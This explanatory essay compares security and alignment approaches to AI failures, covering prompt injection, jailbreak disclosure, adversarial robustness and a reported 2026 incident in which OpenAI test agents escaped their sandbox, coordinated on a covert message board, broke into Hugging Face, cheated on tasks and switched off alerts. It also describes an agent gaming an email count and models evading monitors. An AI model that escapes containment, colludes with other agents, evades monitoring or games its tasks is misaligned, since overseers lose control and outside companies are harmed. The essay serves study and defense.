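Prompt injection targets applications built on language models. The developers of these applications combine their own instructions with text from elsewhere in a single prompt and rely on the model to keep the two apart. David C gives the example of a system that uses a model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it.

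In both cases, someone has supplied data that the system treats as an instruction. But a language model has nothing that corresponds to the gap in the database command. It receives one series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. If the developers add a label saying that the CV is only data, the label becomes part of the same series. The label makes the model less likely to follow the hidden sentence, but cannot rule it out.

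Researchers are trying to detect injected instructions, train models to prioritize the developers' instructions, and mark outside text more clearly. David C argues that these methods all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. His argument applies to current models and does not rule out building a model with separate channels for instructions and data.

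David C recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy." In security, a confused deputy is a program that a user with less authority can trick into misusing its authority. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can't repair a language model in this respect. He recommends that they reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the damage it could do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

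He advises first that developers learn about this kind of attack, and that whoever is responsible for the risk accept that no product will remove it. The system should then use ordinary code to restrict what the model can do, since an attacker who controls the model can use every tool connected to it. He likes a simple rule, taken from a public exchange between two developers, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of anyone whose text it reads. A model that reads email from strangers should therefore have access only to tools that a stranger may use.

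David C also recommends making attacks harder, for example by marking outside text. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword the instruction, and against vendors who claim to stop prompt injection altogether. He advises operators to keep detailed logs, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually need several tries, so a series of failed attempts to use a tool may reveal an attacker who is still practicing.

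The post is less pessimistic than it can seem. He recommends marking as a partial measure, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that he thinks detection, training and marking are doomed to failure. To call a defense a failure because it is incomplete is to judge it by the standard used for SQL injection, the comparison he was warning against.

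The NCSC had once encouraged that comparison. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the agency had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future." The comparison may still prove right about the damage. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and safer defaults spread only after a decade of break-ins. He fears a similar wave now that companies are building language models into most applications.

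### A weakness that nobody can patch and an aim that nobody intended

David C's colleagues make a different error from Ruth's. They treat a statistical weakness as something they can patch. Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes offers customers a nonexistent discount when they describe a personal hardship. A specialist finds a conversation in which a customer mentioned losing a job, adds a filter for that phrase, confirms that the same conversation no longer produces a discount, and closes the case. The next customer mentions a flooded kitchen and is offered the discount. The specialist should have measured how often the chatbot offers nonexistent discounts across many kinds of appeal, and used ordinary code to reject any discount that isn't on the shop's list.

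When a model itself pursued an unintended goal, Ruth treated this as a fault in the model's environment. An office manager might do the same after asking an AI agent to reduce the number of unanswered customer emails to zero. The agent archives them all unread. The manager removes its permission to archive, and the next day it sends every customer a one-line reply that answers nothing. The permission was worth removing, but the agent is still working to lower the count and will use whatever means remain. To understand this behavior, a researcher would vary the task to see whether the agent answers properly when nobody counts the emails, or when it is told that the manager will read the replies.

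The follow-up test usually distinguishes the two. The chatbot repeats the same failure when customers use different words, whereas the email agent takes a different action toward the same end.

Sometimes the test environment really is at fault. LobsterBlog reports that in a test of an OpenAI model involving the evaluation firm Irregular, the target's made-up address happened to match a real website, which the model broke into. The model was attacking the address it had been given, so correcting the address and cutting internet access would fix most of the problem. Irregular has since cut internet access for all the models it tests.

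The same diagnosis doesn't fully explain the incident in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), which describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into another company's systems to steal the test's answers. Thomas Ptacek, a security practitioner whom Willison quotes, thinks that a 2025 model with suitable tools could have done this in most networks, and that it surprises only people who assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs). He may well be right about the sandbox, but that doesn't explain why the model went looking for the answers instead of solving the test.

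Part of the difficulty is that people use "AI safety" and "AI security" inconsistently, as the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) observes. Lin and colleagues propose separating the terms by intent, so that safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that if noise changes the message, Bob's calculation will no longer match. But Eve can alter the message on purpose and calculate a new checksum. To detect such tampering, Alice and Bob need a code calculated with a secret key that only they have.

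The illustration shows why each field needs its own tools, but it leaves out the case that matters most for Ruth's work. If Alice herself writes a harmful message, the checksum will match and the secret key will prove that the message is hers. An agent that cheats with permissions it legitimately holds is in Alice's position. Lin and colleagues reasonably class misaligned objectives under safety, since no person intended the harm. But unlike noise on a line, such an agent may also work around the obstacles in its way, much as an attacker would.

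The closest concept in security to a misbehaving model is the insider threat, an employee who abuses legitimate access. Sinha and colleagues draw this parallel, noting that the adversary in a misaligned system is the software itself. Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam, responding to the NCSC post in Infosecurity Magazine, also compares agents to insiders and recommends monitoring and containment. The insider threat is a much better starting point than the bug because it focuses attention on what the agent is trying to do. It can still lead a specialist to stop too early. An employer can only restrict, watch or dismiss a dishonest employee, whereas a researcher can run the same agent thousands of times under slightly different conditions and then change how it is trained.

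### What carries over from security

Least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires, carries over almost unchanged. It protects against both kinds of failure because it doesn't depend on knowing why a model misbehaves. An agent without access to the payroll cannot change it, whether the agent is following a hidden instruction or a bad tendency it learned in training. But the rule also limits the work an agent can do. An agent that may not send email can't answer customers, for example, so developers have to weigh the risk of each permission against the work it makes possible.

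Security specialists also combine several defenses in case one fails. Suppose three defenses each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. A second language model that checks the first therefore adds less protection than it seems to if the same wording fools both. A fixed limit in ordinary code is less likely to fail on the same attacks as the first model.

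In some respects, the AI side has had the wrong habits, not the security side. Both fields use red teams, groups that play the attacker to find weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on those in computer security. None of the AI papers described a stage for planning the engagement, scanning the system or analyzing its vulnerabilities. The security papers also had a gap, as none described an attack on an AI component. Published papers may not reflect what companies do in private, but newcomers learn from them.

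Many AI red teams test only the model, although a real attacker would target the weakest part of the whole product. Some researchers try to raise a jailbreak's success rate by a few points without asking whether the same information can be found through a web search. A security specialist would start with a threat model and drop such a project early. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a similar criticism and urges AI red teams to draw on security's decades of experience with testing and reporting.

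Sinha and colleagues also describe a communication failure that security's disclosure rules are meant to prevent. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. In computer security, a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this work since 1988, would normally have told every affected company. Longpre and colleagues judge that AI flaw reporting is decades behind software flaw reporting.

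Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) want to import this system. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade their severity, inform all affected companies and allow publication after a limited period. Something like this seems to be needed. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak that got a model to give detailed weapons guidance. The report went to the address that the model's developer, now called SpaceXAI, gives for safety problems, and received only an automated reply.

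Google has declined to run a disclosure program for jailbreaks, saying that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of widely effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A company can block one class quickly even if it never blocks them all, and blocking a dangerous class is still worth doing.

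Some specialists would rather build separate institutions for AI flaws because they fear that security procedures will impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers ignore the boundary between software and AI, so defenders should too. Their argument is convincing for prompt injection but much less so for misalignment, where there is no attacker. In September 2025 they considered the risk that misaligned systems posed at the time very small, but the break-in the following summer has made that judgment out of date.

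The UK authorities have in effect dropped security's usual method of repairing flaws but kept its methods for finding and reporting them, which can work even where the repair method does not. In September 2025, three months before David C's post, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, a government research body, said that bounties for getting past AI safeguards could be a useful way to reduce the risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

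### The dispute over "mostly fixed"

Security engineers are trained to distrust a fix that works only most of the time. In a 2026 essay on AI agents that had escaped their test environments, Alderson writes that a fix for SQL injection that worked 99.99 percent of the time would not count as a fix in security. He argues that AI laboratories have lost this distrust, or never had it. Their main safety tools are classifiers (models that screen requests) and training that teaches a model to refuse. Both let some bad requests through and block some good ones, and people who work with them every day get used to thinking in percentages.

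Alderson says an individual control, meaning the patch for a known weakness, has to work every time, though he doesn't claim that any whole system is perfectly secure. He objects in particular to a statement by Boris Cherny of Anthropic that the company had largely solved prompt injection in practice. The statement came with a chart of results for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier (2026) also discusses in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2 percent of the time with 15. Alderson says a problem is far from solved when one attempt in 500 succeeds. He compares it with an attack on the AES encryption standard that measured tiny differences in timing. Manufacturers redesigned their hardware to stop that attack, even though it needed hundreds of millions of measurements.

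The comparison shows how high security's standard can be, but in that case the manufacturers knew what caused the leak and could remove it. Nobody knows how to remove prompt injection from a language model, and OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that it might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. When security engineers have faced a weakness without a general fix, as with Spectre, they have accepted partial fixes and kept selling the processors. They therefore do tolerate such failure rates when they have no alternative, and they usually say openly that the risk remains.

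That openness is where Alderson's criticism is strongest. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Cherny's fuller statement that the attack success rate falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's own resistance with probes that detect injections and a protective mode in its coding tool. Combining defenses is good security practice, but "about zero" depends on how independent the defenses are and how hard the testers tried. The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with agents that browse the web. Even if attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time, 129 independent tests would show no successes about once in twenty, and a determined attacker doesn't pick scenarios at random.

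The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Alderson would also accept a failure rate of zero in certain predictable circumstances. Developers can often achieve that by applying the strict standard to the code around the model. If a program prevents an agent from sending files after it has read a stranger's email, a hidden instruction in the email cannot make it send them, however persuasive. Microsoft's FIDES, described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, takes a similar approach. It tracks how information flows through an agent system and uses fixed rules to prevent injected text from triggering forbidden actions. The model can still be confused, and its failure rate still matters for everything the rules allow.

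Alderson's standard is harder to apply to misalignment. A tester can count how many injected instructions a model follows, but an agent with an unintended aim may misbehave through actions it is permitted to take, and nobody can list all such actions in advance. Testers have to guess which situations will bring out the behavior, and their count is uncertain if the model detects the test.

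## How OpenAI's responders read the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave several times in the previous weeks. Each time, they either let the work continue or repaired the damaged system and started again. Ruth did much the same when she removed a file permission and closed the case, so the incident is an obvious place to look for a real mismatch.

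The dates and decisions below come largely from OpenAI's own technical report of August 26. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' conduct, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not cover how OpenAI's staff responded.

### Decisions from May to July

OpenAI meant to keep agents off the internet and apart from one another in many of its training runs and tests. In May, some agents began leaving messages for others in a shared internal service. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent doing this and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what it did with the information.

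On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that agents in the test were using the shared service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator-level control of the service the day before, but the responders seem to have missed this, since OpenAI first mentions anyone finding evidence of it on July 5.

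The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. Over the next two days, staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they knew about, started a rebuilt version and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

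The rebuilt service came online early on July 6, but shortly after midnight on July 8 agents found a new route to the internet. By that afternoon they had a new message board. They began breaking into Hugging Face on July 11, and by July 13 they had run their own code on 41 of its servers. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board by then and that about 700 had joined the attack.

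Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. Another internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to stop the test, and on July 20 they found evidence that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents. Infobae's *El incidente de agentes de OpenAI contra Hugging Face tuvo una fase* (2026) reports that an outside researcher later traced agent activity against Hugging Face back to May 13. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed an incident on that date.

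### What the repair left in place

In June and early July, OpenAI staff correctly interpreted the warning signs as coming from a hacking test in which agents had found a software flaw. Developers run such tests to see whether agents can hack, so they expect signs of hacking. The flaw was real, and reporting it helped protect the software's other users.

But this reading left out what the models had been learning. OpenAI was training some of them in May and June, while the message board and the internet access existed. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt tasks, score the results, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behavior more common. If an agent scores well by doing something forbidden, training makes it more likely to do similar things again.

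When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found cases of this. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it, and received a reward. During one training run for the model that did most of the damage, agents increasingly probed systems unrelated to their task. Unauthorized communication stayed about as frequent, but more serious forms of it, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

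Repairing a service does not change a model's weights. The agents that set up the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. They behaved like the email agent that began sending empty replies after it lost permission to archive messages.

OpenAI says only that training "likely" made the idea of a message board more evident. The test also pushed agents toward cheating. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Even a model without bad habits might start looking for a way around a task that it cannot solve and has no good way to abandon.

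Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that gives better evidence that training can produce this behavior. Researchers took 80 of the company's training environments, each a task with its tools and scoring, in which models had cheated or could have. They trained a model on these and tested it in simulations that drew partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. It did not misbehave to that degree before the extra training. However, Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how much such training contributed at OpenAI.

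In early July, OpenAI took the service offline but kept using the model. It eventually acted as though the model was part of the problem. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights, and on July 25 it stopped training the model altogether.

### The dispute over the cause

Security researchers who commented in late July saw mostly ordinary failures. Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar called the breach "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense," according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Most of the attack's roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days failed, and a quieter human intruder would have been harder to catch. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln saw "the exact gap between seeing and stopping" in Hugging Face's tools, which recognized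 an attack but did not page anyone in time.

They were talking about Hugging Face's defenses, a month before OpenAI disclosed its June 27 decision. O'Reilly's phrase fits that decision even better, because people at OpenAI noticed the warning signs, investigated and let the run continue, whereas Hugging Face's alarm was too quiet.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, also blames people more than machines. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, he said that somebody had decided to switch off the models' safeguards. OpenAI's later tests partly support him. The tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI tested with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models have. Even at that lower rate, a company that runs a test many thousands of times can still expect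 some break-ins.

Others think repairs like the one in July cannot solve the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about a different OpenAI model in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, warned developers not to "patch the marginal issue over and over." He accepts that trying a model out in stages can work if developers use what goes wrong to find the underlying problem. If they only patch, he thinks they risk a disaster later. The events of July 5 to 8 fit his warning closely, but they show only that one repair failed. A repair can still give developers time to work on the model.

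On security, OpenAI's report calls for several independent controls. On alignment, it describes the incident as an outlier that needed three things at once: impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. "Outlier" seems too reassuring, because two of these conditions will come up again. Developers deliberately train models to persist, and OpenAI admits that at its scale it struggles to ensure that every training problem has a proper solution.

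These explanations are compatible, since misalignment kept the agents trying to get out and weak defenses let them succeed. Anthropic reached a similar view of its own incidents that summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. It blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, and they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

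The choice of explanation matters most in deciding whether to resume testing. OpenAI could safely resume once it had fixed the flaw in the service if that was the only problem, but if the model had also learned to look for such flaws, staff needed to examine the model first.

### Did imported expertise cause the error?

Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on it are different errors. Whether mismatched expertise caused either error depends on the staff's earlier training, which OpenAI does not describe.

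Less is known about the late-May team than about the other responders. If its members were machine-learning researchers, then the people best equipped to understand the behavior were the first to say nothing about it, and habits from computer security can't explain why.

The simplest explanation for the restart on July 7 is that information did not reach the people who needed it. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May. One team knew, but the leaders who handled the July repair did not know about the message board, and alignment expertise would not have let them weigh evidence they had never seen. Still, this doesn't excuse the restart completely. Responders had found that someone or something had taken control of the service, and they revoked the agents' credentials, so they evidently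 suspected the agents. They could have asked why the agents were doing this before the restart.

The June 27 response is the best candidate for a mismatch because the responders had the important facts. They knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network and which test was responsible, and they judged that the test could continue. Security specialists who trace an alarming signal to an authorized test often close the case, and they are usually right to do so.

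However, routine false alarms could have led anyone to the same decision. OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate, but if hacking tests hypothetically set off 200 alerts a year and 199 were harmless, a responder who dismissed them all would be right 99.5 percent of the time and would have almost no chance to learn what a harmful one looks like. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits made a related point about Hugging Face, saying that the hard part may now be picking the real attack out of the noise.

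The advice to continue could reflect too little security expertise, since good security training might have led to the opposite decision. A penetration tester who found an unapproved route through a client's network would put it near the top of the report. An investigator of break-ins would want to know what else the intruder had reached, and might have found that agents had gained administrator-level control a day earlier.

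The sandbox's design may also have contributed to the breach. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for a service that had its own internet connection, so compromising that one service could end the isolation of all of them. Thomas Ptacek's remark about OpenAI's sandboxes was about this kind of weakness. With a stronger design, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face, even if the responders had made the same judgment.

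Pressure to move quickly is another possible explanation. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about two employees who told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The article relies on unnamed workers and on messages the newspaper saw, and it does not connect the warning to the on-call staff. But staff who know their employer is in a hurry have a reason to keep a test running, whatever field they trained in.

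OpenAI did stop work over a model's behavior in at least one other case. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, describes how the company paused employees' access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. Staff used the failures to design new tests and improve the model before restoring limited access, so haste alone doesn't explain the June decision. The two cases may have turned out differently because different people looked at them, which would fit a mismatch in expertise, or because unwanted actions are easier to recognize in everyday work than in a test that asks for hacking.

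The incident is weak evidence of mismatch. The responders made a sound repair to the wrong problem, which a mismatch would explain, but so would a missing message, a tired responder or a deadline. OpenAI could learn more by separately giving security specialists and alignment researchers the facts of June 27, without the outcome, and comparing how many in each group would stop the run.

If this was a mismatch, it took a long time to discover. The discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face came about three weeks after the advice to continue and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May. Ruth's colleague noticed her error by looking at the next case, but it took a breach at another company and a further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems to reveal any mismatch at OpenAI.

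### Joint incident response

OpenAI concluded that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories." It now wants alignment, safety, security and post-training staff to respond to such incidents together. Post-training staff work on the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behavior, so they are well placed to tell whether a model has learned an unwanted behavior.

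OpenAI is adding rules for misalignment to its existing incident plan. The rules will set out which behavior staff must report, which teams must take part, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. Reportable behavior includes attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. A team that saw what the May team saw would therefore have to report it, even if nothing had broken.

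OpenAI has also changed what happens when staff are unsure about the most severe alerts. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

Whether the new rule works depends on what counts as a false positive. The June responders traced their alert to an innocent-looking source, an authorized test. If a known source is enough to dismiss an alert, the new rule would have let them continue. The rule works only if responders must also show that the agents were staying within the test's limits, and alignment staff may be more useful for judging that than a time limit.

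Joint response would help with several of the possible causes at once, because it brings in other kinds of expertise, moves information between teams and gives someone clear authority to stop. That makes it a sensible remedy, but its success would not show whether mismatched expertise, poor communication or unclear authority had caused the original error.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying post, it accepts slightly more blame, writing that they "should" have and admitting weaknesses in how it handled and passed on the signals.

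### Dismissed flags at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed a related error on August 31. Its automated monitors flag faults in training environments, such as tasks that a model can cheat on or cannot solve, and human reviewers decide what to do about each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for too long.

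These flags were about faulty tasks, not agents that were misbehaving at the time, but a model that trains on such tasks may learn to cheat. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect control over environments contributed to its own incidents that summer.

Overwork is the most likely explanation for the habit of dismissing warnings. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them, and faults were accumulating faster than they could fix them. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them, and reinstated those only after repair. The company does not say what fields the reviewers came from or how many flags they wrongly dismissed. But judging a training task is machine-learning work, so the habit is probably not limited to people from computer security.

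Anthropic is responding by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also expects to work more closely with the people who build the environments. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, stricter criteria make it harder to continue by default. But unless the monitors become more accurate, stricter criteria also create more work for reviewers who were already struggling to keep up.

### Evidence on the new procedures

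OpenAI has replayed the recorded July activity with its expanded monitoring switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test favors the expanded monitoring, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the same incident.

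A real case in September is more convincing. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes* reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. The company noticed and stopped the activity much faster than in June. But stronger containment is again a fix to the model's environment, so the pause alone does not show that staff had begun to ask what the model had learned.

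The monitoring system now passes flagged cases to automated investigators, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes separate ones for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox, while the alignment investigator looks for behavior worth studying. If both had examined the June alert, someone might have received a report on the agents' communication even after the on-call staff decided to let the test continue.

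METR and Redwood Research found ways for agents to evade OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes when The Straits Times published *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. According to IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened and switched off some internal alerts, and it had no satisfying explanation for why.

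Joint response also depends on staff being willing to tell other teams bad news. On October 9, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had fired three safety employees involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The three dispute the company's explanation. Whoever is right, colleagues who are unsure why they were fired may hesitate to raise the next concern.

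OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a run, according to *How we measure alignment*. A similar check in July would have required staff to look at what the model had learned in May and June before restarting the tests.

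## Robustness researchers and the pursuit of benchmark scores

OpenAI's new reviews rely on measurements, so someone has to decide what to measure before a training run continues or a model reaches customers. Robustness researchers are natural candidates because they have spent more than a decade measuring how machine-learning models behave under attack. Most of that work concerned image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as cat and dog, and it produced a research routine built around a single score. Unlike Ruth, who worked on the wrong problem, a robustness researcher who brings this routine to language models may work on the right problem but use the wrong measure.

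### Adversarial examples and accuracy under attack

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, usually only slightly, so that a model makes a mistake on it. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier recognized with 88 percent confidence. After changes too small for a person to see, the classifier labeled it guacamole with 99 percent confidence.

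Attackers find these changes in much the same way that developers train models. In training, a program calculates how the model's error would change with each weight, which is called the gradient, and uses it to adjust the weights so that the error shrinks. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient for the pixels, then adjusts them slightly to increase the error. The attacker repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

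Researchers turned this into a routine. They fixed a dataset, often CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They also fixed a limit on how much an attacker could change each picture, for example by letting each pixel move at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They then attacked the test pictures and reported the model's accuracy under attack, the share of pictures it still labeled correctly. Researchers who raised that number had a result they could publish.

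The routine made progress measurable. A model either labels a picture of a cat "cat" or doesn't, so it's clear whether an attack worked, and two teams using the same dataset and limit on pixel changes can compare their results directly. The limit is artificial, since a real attacker could put a sticker on the object or swap the whole picture. But a model that fails when an image's pixels barely change is unlikely to withstand larger changes, so small changes were a reasonable place to start.

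Its weakness is that the score depends on the attack as well as the model. Suppose a tester attacks 100 pictures and fools the classifier on 20 of them, which gives an accuracy under attack of 80 percent. If a better attacker could have fooled it on 95, its true worst-case accuracy is at most 5 percent. The test gives only an upper limit:

true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attack that the tester tried

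A researcher can raise the reported robustness score by making the model stronger or the attack weaker, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

### The record of broken defenses

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how often defenses had looked strong because the attacks used to test them were weak. They re-examined nine defenses from papers accepted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out those with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to stop only attackers without access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which keep an attacker from calculating a useful direction in which to change the input.

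A simple defense of this kind rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the classifier sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the calculated gradient is zero for every pixel and the attack stalls. Pictures that would fool the classifier still exist within the limit. The attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding left the picture unchanged, then testing the altered picture against the full defense. Other defenses change the picture at random, and the attacker gets around them by averaging the gradient over many random versions.

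With methods like these, Athalye and his co-authors broke six of the seven defenses completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent. They partially broke the seventh, which kept 55 percent accuracy on an easier dataset of handwritten digits. The remaining two defenses used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. One of them kept 47 percent accuracy under the usual limit on changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, and the new attacks did not contradict the claims made for it. The routine had therefore produced one solid advance, but researchers could not have identified it from the scores alone.

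The paper also listed five warning signs of a weak test. One is that an attacker without access to the model does better than an attacker with full access. Another is that the attack fails on some pictures even when the attacker may change them without limit, even though such an attacker could replace a cat with a dog. The paper warned that these signs might not reveal every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) says that researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test, and that some defenses with obfuscated gradients could pass it.

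By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that particular defense, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether this had solved the problem by attacking thirteen defenses from three leading conferences. They got around all thirteen, and most turned out to add no robustness. Carlini's accompanying post, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), counts only three papers without an adaptive attack, so the other ten teams had tried and failed to break their own defenses before outsiders did.

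All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, but this isn't a failure rate for the whole field, because they chose defenses that illustrated different ideas. They made the selection before knowing the results, so they weren't just picking easy targets. They also needed no new techniques to break the defenses. The researchers who proposed the defenses had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the fault was "methodological rather than technical."

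In his talk, Carlini showed how small the oversight could be. A defense from a top security conference had 92 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures and about 100 percent under its authors' own attack. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was evidently pushing the wrong way. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

The best defenses had stalled too. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks published in 2020, had risen steadily up to that year but leveled off over the next four. Carlini said the field had produced more than nine thousand papers over the decade, with very limited progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve. He advised alignment researchers to avoid problems that require solving adversarial examples, because such projects will probably fail. The plateau was visible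 because the benchmark was fairly good. If each team had used its own weak attack, reported accuracy could have kept rising.

### From pictures to language models

Tomas, a hypothetical robustness researcher, joins a team that must decide whether a chatbot is safe to release. Their threat model is a person with a biology degree who wants help producing a pathogen. Tomas collects 500 known jailbreaks and finds that 150 of them work. He trains the model until only 5 do, and reports that the attack success rate has fallen from 30 percent to 1 percent. But his colleagues need to know whether that person could get useful help by spending several weeks inventing new wording. They can't learn this from the success rate on known jailbreaks, even if Tomas lowers it to 0.5 percent.

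Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* why a better benchmark is hard to build. They argue that the problems of adversarial ML, the study of machine learning under attack, have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field turned to language models. They first made the argument in 2025 and presented it at the ICML conference in 2026.

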